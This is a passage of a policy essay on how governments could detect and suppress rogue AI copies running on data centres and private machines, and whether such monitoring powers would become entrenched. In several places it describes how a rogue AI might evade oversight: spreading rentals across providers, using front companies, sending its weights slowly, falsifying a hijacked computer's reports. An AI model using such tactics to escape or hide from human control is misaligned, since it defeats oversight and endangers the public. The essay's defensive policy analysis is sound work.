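Barnett wants governments to require location checks on the next generation of AI chips. Owners couldn't turn the checks off, and a chip that failed one would stop working. Existing measures are much weaker. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built location software that its customers could choose to install. Earlier that year, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad.

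Chips already in use are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that police and intelligence agencies look for them through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. A register limited to data-centre chips would give a government almost no information about most people, because most people don't own one.

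### Checking customers and workloads

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and some AI researchers want cloud companies to do the same. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how close twenty monitoring and control measures are to being usable, and judges that identity checks need some engineering and coordination but no new research. A provider would verify the customer's identity, owners and key staff, and ask how the customer planned to use the computers. US presidents have twice called for such checks on foreign customers, and the Commerce Department published draft rules in January 2024.

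If server providers checked their customers' identities, a rogue AI would need a stolen identity, a front company or a human helper to rent from them. This would slow it down, but it could spread its rentals across several providers so that none of them saw the total. Identity checks also wouldn't stop an AI from breaking into machines.

Cloud companies already record the type of chip each customer uses, the hours of use, the power drawn and the network traffic, so that they can bill for them. Software trained on such measurements has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and billing records don't cover computers that companies own rather than rent.

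Checking for AI training is also the wrong way to find a rogue AI population, which would spend most of its time running finished models, as millions of legitimate customers do. To tell the two apart, an inspector would need to know which model was running and for whom. One design that Scher and Thiergart discuss adds a secure processor that saves snapshots of a chip's memory and compares them with what the customer declared. A snapshot could contain medical records or private messages, so taking one would be far more intrusive than checking a billing record, unless the processor could compare the data without showing it to anyone.

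Tamper-resistant meters built into the chips to count their calculations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips, so widespread use is roughly five and a half to eight years away.

Most of this research assumes that a government is hiding its chips from a rival. Suppressing rogue AI would be easier in one respect, since the owner of a hijacked computer usually wants it cleaned and would give investigators access. But a capable AI controlling it might falsify the computer's reports without the owner knowing.

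### Why monitoring would spread to smaller machines

Inspectors could check 100,000 AI chips at one data centre, but they would have to visit 6,250 sites if the same chips were spread out in clusters of 16. Whether inspecting only the largest sites is enough therefore depends on how many chips a dangerous AI needs.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose shows how quickly this can change. It would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would monitor training that used more than 10²². Owners could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored buildings. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the cluster runs at half its full speed, the arithmetic is as follows:

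1. The 16 chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They reach the monitored level in about two weeks but need about four years to reach the banned one.
2. Better algorithms have historically cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Over four years, that is a factor of 81.
3. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations at the start would then need only about 1.2 × 10²², which the same 16 chips could perform in 18 days.

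To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of three each year.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Largest cluster allowed outside monitoring | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 H100s | $167,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 H100s | $56,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 of an H100 | $19,000 |
| 4 | 0.2 of an H100 | $6,000 |

By the fourth year, the limit would be about the speed of the best gaming graphics card sold in 2025. This assumes a yearly factor of three, the lowest rate Barnett cites. At the highest, a factor of 60, the limit would fall to about a quarter of one chip's speed in the first year. Chips also tend to get cheaper, so more people would own machines above any given limit.

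Distance between data centres is less of a barrier to large training runs than it used to be, because developers are learning to train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could secretly combine for a large training run. They conclude that governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

All this concerns training, but a rogue AI population only needs to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, about the size of the top open models. The proposed treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. From the first day, then, a limit strict enough to prevent dangerous training would be too loose to suppress rogue AI. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, which is partly why they want to stop dangerous models from being trained at all.

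Proposals for international agreements on AI differ on where controls should begin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which only four set numerical limits. Their thresholds for banning a training run differ by a factor of 1,000. The amount of hardware that would trigger licensing or monitoring ranges from 16 H100s to the equivalent of about 1,000.

Scher and colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict AI research instead, so that the limit could stay where it was. But officials would then have to monitor people instead of machines, interviewing and keeping track of the researchers who could improve the algorithms, probably thousands or tens of thousands. The restrictions would also work much less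 well once AI systems could do the research themselves.

The same proposal acknowledges that a government could misuse centralised data centres and lists of researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse, since whoever built an obedient superintelligence could hold unrivalled power, with perhaps one to ten people in control. That danger is a serious reason to accept monitoring that prevents superintelligence, but a much weaker reason to accept monitoring aimed at less capable AI systems that are already loose.

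### Watching traffic and payments

If a rogue AI can run on unregistered machines, investigators have to look for its network connections. Barnett suggests that internet providers could search for the data transfers typical of training spread over many sites, although a skilled operator might disguise them.

An AI that copied itself to a home computer might be easier to notice than one that copied itself to a data centre. One terabyte is more data than an average American household uses in a month, but transfers of that size are routine in a data centre. Sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but an AI could also compress its weights or send them slowly over several weeks.

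Internet providers could do this monitoring without reading anyone's messages, because it needs only the addresses, times and amounts of data. Those records still show which services a person uses and when. A household with a new backup service would also look much like one with a rogue AI, so investigators would have to follow up many innocent transfers.

Investigators could also trace payments, because an AI with money could rent the servers it runs on. US banks already have to report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million reports with the Treasury in the 2023 fiscal year. A government could have banks also look for signs that software is running an account. This would require little new infrastructure, but it would expose more legitimate customers to scrutiny as people let AI agents shop and pay bills for them. An AI could also avoid banks for some purchases by using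 cryptocurrency.

### Removing software from private machines

The best precedent for removing rogue AI comes from botnets, which are groups of infected computers that criminals or spies control remotely. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the US government replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. The government's servers then sent the infected machines a command to stop running the malware. Officials deleted it only from machines whose owners agreed.

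The FBI's powers have grown since then. Investigators used to need a warrant from each judicial district where they wanted to search a computer. A rule change in December 2016 allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts. In April 2021, without asking the owners first, the FBI removed back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of American email servers. Between August 2024 and January 2025 it deleted a Chinese spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States, under nine warrants.

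These operations were fairly narrow. Judges approved them, each warrant had an end date, and the FBI tried to notify the computers' owners afterwards. French investigators had found that the PlugX program contained a command to delete itself. The FBI said it had tested the command and found that it did not affect anything else on the computer or collect the owner's files.

A rogue AI would be harder to find and delete. PlugX was the same program on every machine and ran commands from whoever controlled its server, whereas an AI agent might rewrite its own code and would have no reason to include a deletion command. Investigators might then have to search a computer's files and memory to find it, and a warrant for that search would expose much more of the owner's life.

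Removal doesn't always last, even with ordinary malware. Police in several countries took over the Emotet botnet in January 2021 and deleted its software that April, but new infections appeared in November. In January 2024, the FBI announced that it had cleaned hundreds of home and office routers that Chinese hackers had taken over. It warned that restarting a router could leave it open to infection again. The authorities may therefore have to clean the same machines repeatedly.

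The Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, suggests that suppression can sometimes be much less intrusive. It infected millions of computers and generated a new list of web addresses each day to check for instructions. By 2009, each day's list had 50,000 addresses. Security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to block the addresses or register them first. The worm survived on hundreds of thousands of machines for years, but its makers could do little with it. Nobody had to search those computers, although the companies could see the internet addresses of infected machines that tried to connect. This worked because Conficker depended on outside instructions, which an AI that made its own plans wouldn't need.

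### Shutting down data centres and networks

A government that couldn't clean infected machines might try to switch them off. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) covers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. The options it covers are electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre, which would probably do less damage if investigators knew where the AI was.

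A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics by sending high voltages through their wiring. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would create a field strong enough to do this over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Many of the target computers might still survive, since a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. The pulses would probably damage the power grids that people need to fight back, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

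Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer finds serious problems with each way of doing it:

- Routing: Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States.
- Names: The domain name system turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of it, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Because other servers keep copies of the records, most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
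- Cables: Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, along with satellites and private networks, so a determined AI could find other routes.

An internet shutdown would slow a rogue AI's spread but wouldn't remove it, and people would have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet. Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable and that governments should therefore plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention.

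No country could live with pulses or a worldwide shutdown for long, so neither could be part of a permanent regime. Because these options are weak, governments have a strong reason to look for a rogue AI before it spreads, which means constantly monitoring computers.

Players in RAND's exercises ran into more practical difficulties. The scenario opens after hacked vehicles, drones and infrastructure have killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems and leave the rest running, but didn't know which systems were vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that owned them. The players also noted that officials would depend on network owners for information about what the AI was doing.

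Some players thought that any off switches in connected products would have to be physical, in case an AI had taken over the software. Ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. Two groups discussed whether the public should help, and disagreed about whether people should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

These results are weak evidence of what a government would do. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and only seven were current or former senior officials. Each session lasted two hours. But the players' requests show how planning for an emergency could create permanent infrastructure. An off switch is useful in a crisis only if someone has already installed it, and a targeted shutdown requires an up-to-date list of machines and their owners.

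### AI that hunts other AI

The third option in Vermeer is the only one a government could plausibly keep running for years. It has two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected systems and delete the rogue AI.

An AI built to hunt rogue AIs would need to be good at hacking, capable enough to defeat its target, and still under human control. Vermeer warns that restrictions that keep a hunter safe could also make it too weak to win. But a government could give its hunter whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer considers hunters more likely to work than the other options but still highly speculative.

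A hunter would also intrude more than any other layer. It would enter private computers without permission and examine enough of their contents to recognise an adversary that was trying to hide. In the PlugX operation, a judge could approve one tested command, but nobody could describe a hunter's actions that precisely in advance, because it would have to respond to whatever it found.

Owners could instead install a defensive AI themselves, much as they already use antivirus software. Since 2005, Microsoft has used Windows updates to distribute a tool that removes common malware. This approach would give people a choice and wouldn't require a government to break into their machines. But it would miss forgotten machines and those whose owners refused.

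### Who would run it

The closest thing the United States has to a standing body for AI threats is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. He had met the heads of the country's largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force is due to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, and consumer and religious groups (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

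The choice of leader links the task force directly to counterterrorism. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) traces the director's office to the reforms that followed the attacks. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton's new role extends to domestic technology and economic policy. But a task force can't give itself power to inspect data centres or delete software, so it would have to rely on agencies that already had such powers or ask Congress for new ones.

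A bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine *Reason*. It would also outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. These measures aim mainly to stop companies from building dangerous systems, but the department enforcing them would need to know who had large numbers of chips and what those chips were running.

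No national body could suppress a rogue AI population alone if copies survived abroad. Scher and colleagues propose a council led by the United States and China, with a technical organisation to carry out checks, but they acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. Players in all four RAND exercises wanted a more modest step, a private channel between the two governments for dealing with a rogue AI.

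## Would suppressing rogue AI entrench similar powers?

Each part of a system for suppressing rogue AI could have a good reason behind it and still add to a set of surveillance powers that is hard to remove. The argument that this would happen has four premises:

1. Suppressing a self-sustaining rogue AI population, meaning one that replaces the copies it loses, has no end date.
2. It requires continuous monitoring of machines and networks that people use.
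3. Governments tend to renew open-ended powers and extend them to new uses, and the powers gain defenders.
4. Safeguards won't reliably prevent this.

If all four premises are true, such a system would probably entrench powers like those of counterterrorism. But even if each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. Entrenchment is more likely than that, because powers can become entrenched even if a premise fails, as when Britain made its terrorism powers permanent after the Northern Ireland conflict had largely ended.

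The first three premises depend on what rogue AI would be like and how governments have behaved, while the fourth depends on how well courts, inspectors and technical limits work.

### Does suppression have to be endless?

Investigators might be able to eradicate a rogue AI population without finding every copy at once. A disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, and the same arithmetic applies to software that copies itself. Suppose each running copy produces an average of half a new one before someone removes it, and the population starts at 10,000:

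1. The next generation has 5,000 copies, and the one after that has 2,500.
2. After *n* generations, 10,000 × 0.5ⁿ copies remain.
3. After 14 generations, the expected number is below one.

Governments could declare a rogue AI population extinct once investigators had found no running copy for two years, the waiting period that the smallpox campaign used. Investigators wouldn't have to delete every stored file. Smallpox is gone, although two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the virus.

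Keeping the average below one is the hard part, because it would tend to rise as models came to run on smaller machines. A copy in a forgotten backup doesn't appear in the count, but anyone who found it could restart it, whereas very few people have access to smallpox virus. A cautious government would therefore keep some of the monitoring even after two quiet years.

Better defences might make suppression unnecessary. The online essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper whose researchers are optimistic about protecting American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. The essay argues that such defences, if they worked, would also stop an AI that a hostile state or a single company was using to seize power. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also for RAND, that resilience and risk management should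 be at the core of national AI strategy.

This is a stronger objection than the hope of eradication, because good defences would remove the need for the powers. A hospital that fixes the flaws in its own software doesn't have to know what anyone else's computer is running. People have lived with spam and computer viruses for decades, relying mostly on filters and updates. But defences are difficult to build, as the essay's title acknowledges, and patched software doesn't stop an AI from tricking people into giving it money or passwords. The first premise is therefore likely to hold for a population of rogue AIs that could do serious harm and run on ordinary machines, but much less likely to hold for a weaker population.

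### Whose machines would officials watch?

A rogue AI has no privacy to lose, so a search that found only rogue AI might intrude on nobody. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about drugs in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). It held that police could walk a drug-sniffing dog around a lawfully stopped car without suspecting the driver of carrying drugs, because the sniff revealed only contraband, in which people have no legitimate privacy interest. A scanner that reported only whether a computer was running a known rogue model would work in much the same way.

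Large data centres are also few, and their operators could report totals without revealing what customers are doing. In a proposal Ansari describes, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a limit, without looking at data or code. Electricity meters reveal even less about customers' work, and training a large model can use a lot of electricity. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. But a meter can't distinguish AI from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published figures on how often metering would raise false alarms.

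The privacy problem is greater on machines that people own. A one-terabyte model running on 13 H100 chips would use about 220 kilowatt-hours a day at full power, as much as seven or eight homes. That would be easy to hide in a data centre but not in a house. Looking for the extra power would mean watching homes, which the law protects most strongly. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents had carried out a search, and so needed a warrant, when they pointed a heat camera at a house in Oregon to look for marijuana-growing lamps.

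In 2018, a federal appeals court held that an Illinois city was searching homes when its smart meters recorded household electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed this because the city wanted to modernise its grid and wasn't looking for crimes, but warned that it might decide differently if police could get the data more easily. Using meter data to look for rogue AI would raise the question of whether the court would still allow the searches.

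The drug-dog argument also requires a scanner that responds only to rogue AI. Many people legitimately run AI models at home, and a rogue AI might be a modified copy of one of those models, so the scanner would have to examine what each one was doing. An AI agent that handles someone's email and calendar has a lot of private information, even if the agent itself has no right to privacy.

Attempts to evade detection would push governments towards larger databases. Ansari notes that software that recognises AI training becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several cloud companies. The obvious remedy is to pool the companies' records, which would reveal more about each customer than any one company's records do now.

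The second premise therefore holds, but the intrusion could vary greatly. Chip-hour totals from a few cloud companies would reveal much less than the messages the NSA collects, while searching home computers could reveal more.

### What the counterterrorism record supports

Past cases suggest that a security power with secret results and no expiry date will probably outlast the evidence for it, unless something gives its opponents a chance to challenge it. But security powers don't always grow. Britain ended its section 44 searches, and the United States stopped collecting phone records in bulk. We don't know how often such powers become entrenched, because nobody has listed every security power and counted how many lasted.

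The table applies the conditions that helped people withdraw earlier powers to rogue AI.

| What helped | Would it help with rogue AI? |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the power achieved little | Investigators could count the copies they removed, but a low count could mean that the system was working or that it was missing them |
| A court case | Cloud companies would know about the orders they received and could afford to sue, but most customers wouldn't know |
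| A milder substitute | Yes, if owners could protect their own machines |
| A change of government or an expiry date | Probably as much as for other powers |

Nuclear inspection may be a better comparison than counterterrorism. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years with no planned end, and its inspections haven't expanded to searching homes. Ansari uses the agency as a model for chip controls and argues that hardware only needs to reveal tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

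Bank reporting is a less reassuring precedent. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. The government didn't raise that threshold for half a century, so inflation extended the requirement to more and more ordinary payments without a vote.

Nuclear inspectors can focus on a limited number of sites because few people own plutonium. As long as a rogue AI needs a data centre, the people looking for it could do the same. Once it can run on ordinary computers, bank reporting and Section 702 become closer comparisons. A fixed limit on computing power, like the $10,000 threshold for bank reporting, would affect more people each year. A few manufacturers could still build controls into nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking. If governments miss it, they may have to rely more on searching machines that people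 already own.

The third premise is therefore reasonable for a system that watches ordinary computers, but weak for one that only inspects large data centres.

### How hunting software differs from hunting people

A rogue AI has no religion or ethnicity, so monitoring for one would avoid much of the unequal burden that New York's Muslims bore after 2001. Monitoring cloud services would affect almost everyone who used them, including large companies and members of Congress, so more people with influence would have a reason to limit it.

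The burden would still fall more heavily on people who run their own servers, use anonymity software or develop open models. Proposals to track AI researchers could also revive suspicion of particular groups. The US Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018 and ended it in 2022 after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

AI could also carry out the surveillance, so staff numbers would no longer limit how much an agency can do. An agency with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers. But fewer people would also depend on the threat for their jobs, and software can check a message and discard it without anyone reading it.

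Outsiders might find it especially hard to tell whether the threat from rogue AI persisted. People can see that a bomb has gone off, but a rogue AI's cyberattack could look like the work of criminals or a foreign state. In RAND's exercises, Smith and colleagues found that establishing who was behind the attack was key to shaping the international response. An agency that decided which attacks to blame on rogue AI could overcount them, even in good faith, and few people would have the evidence to dispute its count.

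Software can also be better evidence than most intelligence. An agency that captured a rogue AI could give a copy to an independent laboratory without exposing an informant. The laboratory could test whether the AI could survive and spread without help, although it would have to keep the copy from escaping.

### Who would gain

AI companies are among those asking for stricter rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, an Axios column by VandeHei and Allen (2026), describes several appeals made on 30 November. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block the training or release of dangerous models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold.

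David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect established firms instead of the public. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, an audit costing $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of a company's revenue if it earned $10 billion, but half if it earned $20 million.

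Commentators on the right and left share some of this suspicion. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, argues that tighter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

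Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. Amodei also argues that only a law can make every company comply, since a firm that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence that its concern is sincere.

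The exemptions are a fair answer to Sacks on rules for new frontier models. They would work less well in a system for suppressing rogue AI, because small companies' servers could also host copies of it. As VandeHei and Allen note, AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Officials would therefore have a reason to narrow the exemptions over time, and small companies would then face the costs Sacks describes.

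AI companies could also profit directly from the threat. The firms with the most capable models would be natural suppliers of AI that hunts other AI, and security vendors would sell scanners and defensive software. A company might then help to create the danger, advise on the rules and earn money from the response. None of the proposals from 30 November includes such a system, so it would be unfair to treat them as a bid for contracts to supply one.

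According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a faulty product. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent escapes and doesn't require anyone to monitor their customers. But it can't remove copies that are already loose, and victims would have to trace those copies to a developer. Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated. In September he told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

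Companies' interests don't settle how dangerous rogue AI is, since investors who oppose regulation also have money at stake. But legislators would have to rely on these companies for much of their technical advice. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If that is right, legislators may need to give agencies powers before a crisis, but they would also be slow to notice when those powers had become unnecessary.

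### When could the stakes justify the cost?

Some dangers might be bad enough to justify permanent surveillance even if it became entrenched. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

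The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake.
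- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means at least 15 per cent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. If an easily available technology made such a disaster likely, preventing it would require police to stop almost everyone who tried to misuse the technology. Bostrom describes an extreme system for this, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would respond to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost $140 per person a year. At that rate, monitoring the United States would cost about $48 billion a year, less than half of what the country spent on intelligence in 2024.

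Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts any danger of this kind as a reason for more surveillance, but doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to be different. Even a rarely used system would be a step towards "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

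He also responds to this worry by arguing that a careful project started in a calm period might prevent a worse one started in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. He adds that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used the system. The history of counterterrorism gives the first argument some support, since Congress passed the PATRIOT Act only six weeks after the 9/11 attacks. But officials could still expand the careful system after an attack.

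Bostrom's argument for surveillance applies only partly to rogue AI. It mainly concerns people who misuse a technology, whereas a rogue AI would act without anyone's orders. Cameras around people's necks would show what they typed, but not what their computers were doing in the background. Suppressing rogue AI would therefore require watching machines, and the argument doesn't justify watching everybody's daily life as well. His point about timing applies more directly, because a government couldn't put controls into most of the world's chips after an AI had escaped.

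In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) distinguish a threat, a direct source of harm, from a risk, a condition that might make harm possible later. Treating every risk as a security threat can justify exceptional measures almost everywhere. A running copy of a rogue AI would be a threat, while every computer that could host one would be a risk. Hobson and Corry also fear that a "global security elite" would define humanity's interests to suit itself. Their critique suggests allowing the powers only where there is evidence of actual copies, though it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

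Repression might also create more people who want to cause a catastrophe. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this danger after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A harsh search for rogue AI could likewise lead some people to hide or release copies of it in protest. This is a hypothesis to test, since the main illustration is fictional and isn't evidence that surveillance would backfire. Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance, in addition to Bostrom's proposals.

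In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the danger seriously but wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which civilisation is extremely unlikely to discover something that makes its own destruction nearly inevitable, and he sees a range of positions between the two. This matters for rogue AI because a population of rogue AIs could be dangerous enough to need suppressing while still being far below Bostrom's threshold.

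Some critics overstate Bostrom's claims. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about his paper, discusses a passage often held against him. The reader points out that Bostrom calls continuous surveillance necessary there only if one malicious use of a biological technology could cause a pandemic that killed billions. The passage therefore can't support the same measures against an AI that commits fraud.

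### A mild threat and a catastrophic one

Suppose first that rogue AIs steal computing time, send spam and cheat people out of money. Nobody would expect to eliminate them, so suppression would have no end date. But owners, banks and cloud companies could do most of the suppression with tools they already use, and police could investigate the fraud as they do other fraud. The second premise would hold only weakly, because little new government monitoring would be necessary.

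New monitoring would also be unlikely to pay for itself. If it cost $10 billion a year and prevented half the damage from rogue AI, that damage would have to be at least $20 billion a year without monitoring for the program to break even. In 2024, Americans told the FBI they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime of all kinds, though many victims don't report their losses.

Even so, a mild threat could sustain strong powers. Officials would have new incidents to cite before every renewal, and they could argue that a population that was harmless now might become dangerous later, which legislators couldn't easily disprove.

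In the catastrophic scenario, rogue AIs could kill 15 per cent of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion. Reducing the yearly chance of this by 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 12,000 lives a year, about four times the number killed in the 9/11 attacks, so almost any surveillance looks worthwhile by this calculation.

But nobody can measure a change in risk of 1 in 100,000. If the surveillance system raised the yearly chance of a tyrannical government killing that many people by the same amount, the whole benefit would disappear. Neither estimate would have much evidence behind it, so the size of the possible disaster can't settle the question by itself.

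Surveillance would also have to work extremely well. Suppose a system has a 99.9 per cent chance of catching each dangerous copy, and its misses are independent. With 1,000 copies, the chance of catching them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Catching most copies could still help, because the rest would have less computing power, but it wouldn't provide the near-certain protection that Bostrom's argument requires.

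Despite these doubts, strong evidence that a rogue AI population could kill on this scale would be a good reason to monitor computers more closely. The monitoring would also be most likely to become entrenched in this case, because no legislator would want to be responsible for ending it too early.

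## Safeguards and how well they have worked

If legislators are afraid to end the monitoring of computers too early, people will depend on the limits that apply while it continues. In counterterrorism, governments have mainly relied on approval before a search, limits on what surveillance can be used for, independent oversight and public statistics. They have much less experience with criteria for ending surveillance and with technical limits on what inspectors can see, though both might suit the search for rogue AI.

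### Approval before a search

An approval rule requires an official to convince someone else, such as a supervisor, lawyer or judge, before looking at private data. The best figures on what such rules achieve come from the FBI's US-person queries, which are searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications. Each year in the table runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | Search terms linked to Americans | Change |
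|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3 million | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | down 96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | down 52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | down 90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | up 34% |

The government's first figure for 2021, 3.4 million, counted repeated searches for the same term. Without the repeats, the total is about 3 million, so the change in counting explains little of the fall.

Most of the fall came before Congress acted. In 2021 the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default and began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches. Searches for hacking victims had also inflated that year's total, but the number fell by about 92 per cent even if half of the 2021 searches are excluded.

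According to ODNI, the 2024 act requires FBI staff to write down a reason for each US-person query and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit each query within 180 days. ODNI attributes the lower number of queries partly to caution among staff who were getting used to the rules, so the FBI may have given up some useful searches along with the improper ones.

The totals don't show how many Americans the FBI searched for. One person's name, passport number and email addresses can account for ten terms. If a batch of 50 terms includes one American, the FBI counts all 50. Both practices raise the total, but the filtering tools that worried the surveillance court in 2026 may have kept some searches out of it.

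The restrictions also apply mainly to the FBI, which receives data on only about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets, or roughly 10,600 in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 3,755 search terms linked to Americans in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025, slightly more than the FBI used that year.

### The dispute over a warrant

An FBI supervisor has the same reasons to fear missing a plot as the agent who asks for approval, so critics of Section 702 want a judge to decide. In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212 to 212 tie. The Senate then rejected a narrower version from Senator Dick Durbin, 50 to 42. His amendment would have let analysts run a search without a court order but required one before they read any messages it found, with exceptions such as emergencies.

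Durbin's version would have required far fewer court orders, because most searches don't lead anyone to read a message. He cited 1.58 per cent as the share that did. At that rate, the FBI would have needed about 900 orders for its 2023 searches and about 120 for its 2025 searches. The true number for 2025 might be higher, since staff who search more selectively probably find more.

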